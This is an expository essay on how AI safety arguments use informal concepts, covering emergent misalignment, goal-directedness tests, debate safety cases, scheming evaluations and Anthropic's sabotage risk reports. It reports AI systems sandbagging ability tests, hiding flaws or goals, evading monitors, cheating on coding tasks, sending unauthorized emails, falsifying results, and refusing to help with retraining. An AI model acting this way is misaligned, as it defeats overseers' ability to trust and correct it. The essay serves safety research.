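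ARC currently aims to show that, for any neural network, a method given a short explanation of the network's structure can estimate its average output as accurately as random sampling in about the same time. ARC also requires the method to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it must never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, nothing known about its structure suggests an average output other than 0, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. Until somebody supplies a reason why the other outputs should be the same, a mechanistic method should estimate about 0.0001, because it counts only the 100 observed outputs. This requirement makes it harder for an AI to gain trust by behaving well in tests.

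Neyman's first statement of the goal had the kind of flaw that breakers look for, because the "explanation" could contain the answer. He changed the goal to require one short explanation that helps with many randomly chosen questions about the network. This is progress by the standard of the hollow cube, since anyone can apply the new requirement to a method without knowing whether the goal is achievable.

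In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) exceeded the goal for simple networks with random weights. They proved that when the layers are wide enough and the required accuracy is high, their method needs fewer calculations than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, it beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. But AIcrowd, which runs a public contest with ARC to improve on these methods, notes that the methods break down as networks get deeper, and calls the problem for trained networks "remarkably hard".

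The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still uses informal terms in its research program. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer writes that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", and he explains the idea partly as breaking a network into simple pieces that are each "individually benign" and unable to conspire. ARC would also need an exact way to score outcomes as good or bad, which Winer considers the most neglected part of its plan. Formalizing the reasoning therefore leaves harm to be defined later.

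Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, says ARC's plan relies on two bets. One is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behavior, which he puts at less than 50-50. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

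### What the searchers cannot imagine

The main objection to all these methods is that a failure to find a counterexample may only reflect the limits of the searchers' imagination, as it did with the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a training method has a flaw. If it does, the flaw is equally likely to be an ordinary one, which each breaker has a 50% chance of spotting, or one that takes an idea none of them has. If ten breakers search independently and find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 50% to about 33%. Adding a thousand more breakers who think the same way would leave it at about 33%.

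The game is mostly a way to reject bad proposals, and a clear counterexample is enough to do that, however limited the breaker's imagination is. But this doesn't help anyone who wants to rely on a proposal that has survived.

Another reply is that searchers can get ideas from observation. Simon Lhuilier described the hollow cube about sixty years after Euler stated his formula, after seeing a mineral collection in which some crystals had formed inside others. Experiments on real AI systems can produce similar surprises, which is a good reason for breakers to run them.

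ARC wants to rely less on human imagination. It hopes an algorithm will build up an explanation of a network as the network is trained, even if no person could understand the result. It still matters who or what supplies the explanations, because someone who deliberately looks for misleading arguments can usually push an estimate in the wrong direction, as Christiano and colleagues point out.

Developers could also use a capable AI as the breaker, since it may have ideas that people don't. They could measure its skill by planting known flaws in some arguments and counting how many it reports. But an AI trying to get a flawed argument accepted could report all the planted flaws and withhold the unplanted one.

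## Measuring whether a model is benign or trying

Researchers can also study informal concepts like "trying" and "malign" by experiment. People compared temperatures with thermometers long before physicists could explain what temperature is, and researchers may likewise be able to measure these concepts in trained models before anyone can define them. But if the concepts don't correspond to any real property of the models, a safety argument that uses them has a more serious problem than vagueness, because its claims don't describe the models at all.

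### Separating effort from ability

Christiano defines alignment by what an AI is trying to do, not how well it succeeds. An ordinary test score mixes the two, because a model can fail through lack of ability or lack of effort. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) separates them by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow.

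In one of their tasks, a model has three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of around 10%, so a careful builder takes several readings and averages them. In a separate task, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues use its errors there to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully while building. Goal-directedness is then

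(actual height − random height) / (height its abilities would allow − random height)

where "random height" is the average for two blocks picked at random.

In an invented example, two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to build towers of 16.8 cm, but it builds towers of 16.35 cm. Its score is 1.35/1.8 = 0.75. Another model measures less accurately and could build towers of only 16.2 cm, which it does. It scores 1.2/1.2 = 1, although its towers are shorter. This matches the ordinary idea that someone can do their best and still do worse than a more talented person who isn't trying hard.

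Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this task and three others, such as dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Most models fell short of a full score on at least some tasks. All took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Adding "really go for it" to the instructions helped Gemini 2.0 Flash somewhat, but the model still did much worse than its abilities allowed.

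The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was mostly the same when the researchers measured how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling. It did not match the models' abilities. This is good evidence that "trying" refers to something more than success, at least for these models from 2025 and earlier.

However, the score covers only the goal stated in the prompt. If earlier training rewarded a model for brief answers, it may take few measurements because it is pursuing brevity. An AI that works only for wages, which it spends on paper clips, could score as well as one that shares its user's values. The score is also reliable only if the model does its best when researchers test its abilities. If the first model in the example had deliberately measured badly in the separate task, so that its abilities seemed to allow only 16.35 cm, its score would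 have risen from 0.75 to 1.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore combines tests of behavior with probes, simple programs meant to read information about the goal from the model's internal activity. A probe can show that the model represents a goal, but this doesn't settle whether the model wants to reach it.

### Bad code and bad character

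In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about other subjects. The rate depended heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, cites rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. When the team presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

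Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It would be surprising if models learned each kind of bad behavior separately, since the training examples had nothing to do with dictators. The result is easier to explain if the model already represents something like bad character and training on sabotaged code strengthens that representation. The security course supports this explanation, because it changed the apparent motive for writing the code but left the code almost unchanged. Christiano's "malign" also refers to what a system is aiming for.

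Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect when they fine-tuned models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. They then compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the activity into separate features. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

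Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. A villain is a plausible source of harmful advice, so training on harmful advice makes the model act like a villain in other ways too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with downloadable weights. They searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

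Nadaf looked for the villain persona in a model before any harmful training. He gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same answers twice, with the speaker described once as dangerously reckless and once as careful. The differences in the model's internal activity overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects. Blocking those patterns throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random patterns had no effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how badly it would answer a question after fine-tuning.

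Two of Nadaf's other results fit this account less well. Blocking the patterns also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, which may be why the broad change did not occur. The comparison with the security course did not give the expected result on this model. Versions trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for versions trained on the course material. Nadaf did find a small difference in the expected direction in the first step of training, but it did not show up in the answers.

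### One trait or several

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that different kinds of harmful training often change different things inside models, which is evidence against "malign" being a single trait. Models trained on various kinds of bad advice changed internally in similar ways, but models trained on bad code changed differently. Removing the pattern linked to insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned, although removing the medical model's own pattern made it less so.

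*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that part of the phenomenon comes from superficial features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length. When the experimenters equalized the lengths, the rapid realignment disappeared.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets and tested each resulting model for eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They measured each change as a share of the largest possible increase, so a behavior that rose from 10% to 28% of answers scored 0.18/0.9 = 0.2. After they adjusted for differences between datasets, one common factor explained 77.5% of the variation. A model that became worse in one way usually became worse in the others too, with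 deception as the main exception.

That figure is weaker evidence for a single trait than it seems. The average change across models ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method barely affected Qwen because of its unusual design. A model that hardly changes will have low scores for all eight behaviors, whether or not the behaviors have a common cause. Similarly, if a drug causes rashes and headaches by unrelated routes, patients on high doses will tend to have both. The common factor may therefore partly reflect how strongly each model responded to training.

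The differences between fine-tuned models also matter in practice. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of models that scored the same on the eight questions that most studies use. In 68% of these pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behavior.

So models do seem to connect many kinds of bad behavior, through one trait or a few, but it is much less clear that safety arguments mean this by "malign". Wang and colleagues describe the character that their strongest feature brings out as comically evil. But an AI that politely and efficiently converts whole industries to making paper clips is malign in Christiano's sense, and it need not resemble a villain in a story, so a model could lack this character entirely and still be dangerous.

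### Whether graders agree

All these results depend on which answers researchers count as misaligned, and their criteria differ. Wang and colleagues don't count an AI's wish for more power as misalignment unless it is malicious or illegal, while Domingues and colleagues include questions about acquiring power in their test for anti-human attitudes. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that unclear concepts of this kind, together with weak datasets, lead researchers to overinterpret what models do.

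Written principles may help less than expected. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph, without caveats, assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs. The answers of twelve leading models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

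The researchers then gave three AI graders the full text of OpenAI's published principles and asked whether 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models complied. Pairs of graders agreed between 67.5% and 76.8% of the time, or about 72% on average. That sounds fairly high, but the graders objected to about 40% of the answers on average, and graders who did so at random would agree 52% of the time. A statistic called Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

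(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

On this scale 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Most of the disagreements were about what the principles mean. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 approved the response because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. Nayebi's truthfulness score also doesn't penalize misleading omissions.

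Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to be hard. Graders probably agree more often about everyday ones, so the study doesn't refute the hope that every dangerous failure will be a clear case. The study also provides a practical way to find bad wording. Where OpenAI's own models disagreed most, all five models broke the principles in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. Many of these cases revealed principles that conflict or are open to interpretation.

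Graders who agree with each other may still be wrong. The two AI judges that Domingues and colleagues used had a kappa of 0.80 with each other, but only about 0.6 with a person who labeled some of the answers. For deception, their kappas with the person were 0.44 and 0.36.

### Safety scores that track general ability

A test can also give consistent results while measuring the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether popular safety tests measured anything besides general capability. They combined the results of 12 capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on various safety tests, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

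| Safety test | What it checks | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing what people consider moral | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

The ability tests had an average correlation of only about 0.68 with one another, so the first three safety tests tracked general ability at least as closely as a typical ability test did. A company could improve its results on those safety tests just by training a larger model, and then present this as progress on safety. ETHICS, for example, tests whether a model knows what is moral, which a malign AI could also know. The two tests with negative correlations measure what models do, and the more capable models did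 worse on them.

Researchers measure "calibration" with different exact formulas, and the choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. A model that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time is therefore perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, where lower is better. Ren and colleagues found that among chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

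Later studies have included a check on ability in their measures, as Everitt and colleagues did for trying. Domingues and colleagues tested for lost ability because a model damaged by fine-tuning might give bad answers out of incompetence. For the four behaviors where this was a concern, the correlation between worse behavior and lost ability was never stronger than 0.27. When they fine-tuned models on harmless answers to mostly the same questions, bad behavior showed almost no increase. These results make it unlikely that emergent misalignment is mainly a loss of ability. They don't show whether today's safety tests would still rank models by general ability, the question Ren and colleagues examined.

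### Models that pass the tests

Wang and colleagues also studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems. It scored 0% on their main test for misalignment, but on other tests it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight than before the training. Its "toxic persona" feature was also more active. The feature became more active even when only 5% of a model's training examples were bad, although that model still scored 0% on the main test. Measuring internal activity can therefore reveal problems that a model's answers to questions do not.

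But the researchers found the feature by studying models that misbehaved openly. Nobody knows whether it would be active in a model that was waiting for an opportunity to act against people. If developers trained models to keep the feature quiet, Goodhart's law suggests it would soon become a less reliable measure. Some treatments for emergent misalignment already make ordinary tests less reliable. Domingues and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which treated models passed the standard questions but misbehaved again when a prompt contained certain cues.

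Those models only had to respond to a cue. A more capable model might work out that it was being tested and behave well until the test ended. Repeating the test would then give the same reassuring result.

It is also unsafe to assume that the trends hold for more capable models. The two newest models that Domingues and colleagues studied changed least under harmful training, but a model's size had no clear relation to how much it changed. In the 2024 results, more capable models were more sycophantic, so someone who tested only small models would have underestimated sycophancy in larger ones.

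## Informal notions in safety cases written for AI systems

Good test results are reassuring only if the tests cover the situations that matter, and somebody has to argue that they do. Engineers who build aircraft, railways and nuclear plants make such arguments in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a stated setting. AI researchers and developers have started to write similar documents, which contain mathematics and test scores but also informal terms such as "honest" and "misaligned goals".

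### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a top claim and splits it into subclaims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. For example, an engineer might split "this elevator won't injure its passengers" into "the car won't fall" and "the doors won't crush anyone", and support both with test results. The engineer also needs a side-claim that these are the only serious ways passengers could get hurt. If passengers could also die in a fire, the argument would fail even though both subclaims were true.

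Writers often draw the argument as a diagram, with ovals for claims and boxes for evidence. They may add defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence. One defeater for the elevator is that the engineer tested a new cable, but the elevator has an old one. The diagram shows readers which claims have no evidence, but it doesn't make "injure" or "serious" more exact.

### A safety case based on debate

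*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger is that it sabotages the research, perhaps by faking data. The agent works for about 12 hours in a data center with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data center.

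Developers would train the agent through debates between two AI systems. One breaks its answer into smaller claims, the other assigns probabilities to them, and a model that imitates human judges helps decide the rewards. The hope is that honesty is the best strategy for both. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, and their case rests on four main claims:

| Claim | Mathematical part | Informal part |
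|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium | Neither debater could do much better with a different policy | Whether real training gets there |
| In any such equilibrium, at most a fraction ε′ of answers are wrong | The error rate and the rules of debate | What is true, and whether human judges can recognize it |
| During use, the error rate stays below ε | The error rate | What counts as one action |
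| With that error rate, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome | The number of bad actions that sabotage would take | "Bad", "unacceptable" and the list of possible harms |

The plan is to support the claim about correct answers with a theorem comparing debate to an imaginary procedure, M, that spells out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each line of reasoning. If every claim had ten subclaims and the arguments went six levels deep, M would need a million judgments. A debate needs only one judgment because it follows a single line of reasoning. The theorem would show that debaters in equilibrium give nearly the same answers as M.

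To argue that the AI system M's answers are true, Buhl and colleagues rely on the judges being competent and on debate being a good way to find the truth. They point out that a debater might use a term in different senses in different subclaims, just as a safety argument can use "benign" in different senses. No judge sees the whole argument, so even M could accept a false conclusion. An older form of debate prevents this by having debaters cross-examine each other, but the form Buhl and colleagues have in mind does not prevent it.

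Human judges may also share mistakes, which training doesn't average out. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this is a serious problem for alignment research, because many of its tasks have no clear criteria for success and people make systematic errors in judging them. AI systems doing this research could then, without intending to deceive anyone, produce work with errors that nobody notices, and people could combine that work into an overconfident safety assessment.

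Buhl and colleagues avoid one informal concept, "scheming". Instead of a definition of it, their case needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the agent isn't passing up large rewards during training. Suppose the agent wins 60% of its debates but could win 80% by using a counterargument that it would rather people didn't learn about. It fails the requirement, whatever its motive. Nobody knows how to obtain such a guarantee, but the goal is clearer than "show that the agent isn't scheming".

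### Where the mathematics meets the deployment

The case only covers low-stakes settings, which Christiano defined in 2021. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, and k the number of decisions between one round of retraining and the next. The stakes are low if ρk is small compared with everything that could be lost. Over T decisions, the total loss is then at most proportional to

ρk√T + ρε′T

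The first part grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so its contribution to the average loss shrinks towards zero, but the second part's contribution doesn't. If the worst decision costs $1,000 and 0.1% of answers are wrong, the loss stays on the order of $1 per decision.

Somebody still has to estimate ρ. A false sentence in a research paper usually does very little harm. But if it persuades a company to trust an unsafe model, it could do more harm than anyone can calculate, in which case the formula gives no useful limit.

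Buhl and colleagues argue that sabotage would take many bad actions and that the agent is unlikely to take enough of them in a single run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about 1 in 10 million. But an agent that behaved perfectly in nine runs and took ten bad actions in the next would have the same error rate, and its sabotage would succeed in one run out of ten. Developers would keep retraining the agent as it works, which should make it harder for the agent to concentrate its errors in one run. The low probability of sabotage therefore depends on how well the retraining works as well as on the error rate.

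Buhl and colleagues deliberately left two boxes in the diagram empty. One is for evidence that untried strategies are the main way training could fail, a claim they call "mostly a hunch". The other is for evidence that M's answers don't change when the probabilities change slightly. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

### Can a safety case rest on alignment?

About six months earlier, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, had advised developers against relying mainly on alignment. They split the risk into three factors:

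P(harm from scheming) = P(AI can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI can scheme, and a 2% chance that a scheming AI gets past the safeguards. If developers assume that any AI able to scheme will do so, the risk is 1%. If they could show that only one in a hundred such AIs would scheme, the risk would fall to 0.01%. Balesni and colleagues thought the science was "too nascent to make alignment a core safety argument". They wanted developers to argue mainly that an AI can't scheme, that it can't do serious harm, or that safeguards would stop it, and to use evidence of alignment only as support.

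This advice reduces the role of informal concepts but doesn't remove them. Balesni and colleagues define scheming as pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically, and the word "scheming" appears in all three factors. A stricter reading of "strategically" would make the first factor smaller, but only because it would leave out the harm that less strategic AIs might do.

AI systems have since become more capable, so it is harder to argue that they can't scheme or do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues described their safety case sketch as the first detailed one to focus on alignment, though they didn't think anyone could yet make a strong safety case based on alignment. Anthropic has begun to publish assessments that rely heavily on claims about a model's goals.

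### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

The first assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a practice exercise that mainly concerned the model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called it a "risk report" because it described the existing level of risk, whereas "safety case" might have implied that the risk was below some limit set in advance. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe, and were "moderately confident" that it had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals.

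Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 centers on "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", which could motivate a model across a wide range of ordinary situations and lead it to commit catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic distinguishes these from context-dependent misalignment, in which a model has a dangerous goal only in a few situations and neither pursues nor hides it elsewhere. The company considers its case against context-dependent misalignment weaker because the results depend on which situations it tests.

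METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the four main claims in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026):

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Agrees |
| Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agrees |
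| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Its limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans makes ambitious harm very difficult under monitoring | Significant issues | Agrees |

METR's uncertainty about this claim matters because passing the assessment is weaker evidence of safety if a model with hidden goals is also likely to pass. Suppose there is a 1% chance that training produced hidden goals, and that a model without them always passes. If a model with hidden goals has a 20% chance of passing, a pass lowers the risk of hidden goals from 1% to about 0.2%. If it has a 90% chance of passing, a pass lowers the risk only to about 0.9%. METR worried that Opus 4.6 might recognize artificial tests, and wanted Anthropic to study how often this happened and how it affected the model's behavior.

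The claim about training relies partly on similarity. Anthropic argues that people had used the previous model, Opus 4.5, widely without seeing signs of such goals, and that Opus 4.6 is similar enough to expect the same of it. This resembles the step from one benign AI to the next in Christiano's induction. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot use the argument to show in advance that all its future models will be safe. After seeing unpublished details, METR thought the changes between the two models might already be too large for strong reassurance.

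Anthropic also argues that its training tasks are too "narrow" to reward a model for seeking power, but admits that it has no satisfactory definition of "narrow". Instead of defining it, Anthropic had Opus 4.5 read the code for each task and score, from 0 to 100, how likely the task was to encourage power-seeking or broad attempts to change the world. No task scored above 18. The scan failed on 4% of the tasks, according to METR, though people at Anthropic did a basic check of those. METR recommended using several different AI models for such reviews, in case one misses something important.

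### What would count against the claim?

In testing, Opus 4.6 sometimes sent unauthorized emails to finish a task, and sometimes falsified results when its tools failed. Anthropic saw a pattern of overeagerness and thought a simple goal of completing assigned tasks explained it well. METR added examples of its own, including a set of long programming tasks on which the model cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR didn't take these as strong signs of coherent misaligned goals, but thought other, possibly more severe misbehavior might have gone unnoticed.

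METR also objected that Anthropic never specifies, even roughly, how much or what kind of misaligned behavior would be incompatible with its conclusion. METR rated this a minor issue, but it matters more to anyone who wants to test the concept, because almost any single incident can be attributed to overeagerness afterwards. If Anthropic had announced that, for example, hiding an action from a monitor in more than one run in 10,000 would count against the claim, reviewers could have checked. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but it could be set before anyone knew the result.

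One test measured whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete a side task while appearing to work on something else. The model succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic concluded that a model this skilled and with a real hidden goal would almost certainly be caught, but also wrote that the test had no "crisply defined threshold for concern". The conclusion is reasonable if the model has to succeed many times, but 18% is not low if one success is enough. METR expected that further training could raise the score, although Anthropic had told it privately that flaws in the experiment had probably overstated the model's ability.

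Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Three initially said this was likely and two said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers when the company followed up, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model could do it. The five may have misunderstood the question, since "replace" can mean several things, but METR noted that the follow-up could have put pressure on them.

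METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. The review was not fully independent because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though METR reports that the company's only redaction was a rephrasing of one minor point. METR was more critical of a separate Anthropic report from February 2026. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it wrote that the section on automated research and development did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low.

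In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). The rating can therefore change with new evidence, but a reader can't tell from the two labels alone whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

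### Standards in ordinary language

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution, a long document in plain English that describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. The company's safety arguments now refer to this document. The threat model in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview covers actions that go against the constitution or are "self-evidently undesirable".

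The constitution asks Claude to be "broadly safe", which mainly means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Claude may still object openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong. Critics argued in March 2026 that this blurs corrigibility with a looser idea of safety. Suppose Anthropic decides to make Claude less cautious about medical questions and asks it to write the training examples. If Claude thinks the change is wrong, it could refuse to write them without interfering with the retraining. That seems broadly safe, but an AI that was corrigible in Christiano's sense would help people correct it. If a safety argument depends on Claude helping with corrections, evidence that Claude doesn't resist them isn't enough.

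One reply is that an AI that helped with every correction would also help people with harmful aims. The constitution gives another reason for the mixture: an AI that cared only about conforming to people's wishes would have no other values to fall back on if it stopped conforming. These are good reasons to want the looser property, but anyone writing a safety case still has to decide which property each step of the argument needs.

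### Lessons from older safety engineering

In September 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because fuel had reached a hot air duct, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which should have identified this danger. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years. They had treated the safety case as paperwork and left more than 40% of its listed hazards open. He recommended shorter, clearer documents, and wanted to call them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of trying to prove safety.

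A good record is still evidence, and METR was right to take weeks of public use into account. The Nimrod's record was harmful because people used it as a reason not to look for hazards. It also provided little evidence about rare combinations of events, such as a fuel leak close to an exposed hot duct.

Careful authors also make mistakes in safety arguments. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (William Greenwell and colleagues, 2006) reports errors in real safety cases, such as generalizing from too little evidence, leaving out important evidence and using words ambiguously. Formal notation doesn't help much with these errors. If an engineer enters "if the pump passed three tests, it will never fail" as a premise, a program that checks logic will accept it.

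Researchers have proposed methods for calculating how confident people should be in a safety case. *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017), by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, examined such methods and found that their inventors had usually offered an example with a plausible result instead of testing whether the method gave trustworthy answers. The paper showed that the methods could give implausible answers, and concluded that nobody should rely on them for critical systems without further validation.

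Suppose a method averages the confidence in each piece of evidence. If nineteen inspections of an aircraft each get 99%, and the twentieth gets 0% because fuel was dripping onto a hot duct, the average is still about 94%.

Most of the errors described in these three studies concern what the words mean or what the evidence supports, and engineers found them by reading the arguments and inspecting the systems. The studies don't show that formal notation is useless, because none of them compared the same arguments with and without it. Notation can expose a missing step, as the empty boxes in the debate sketch do.
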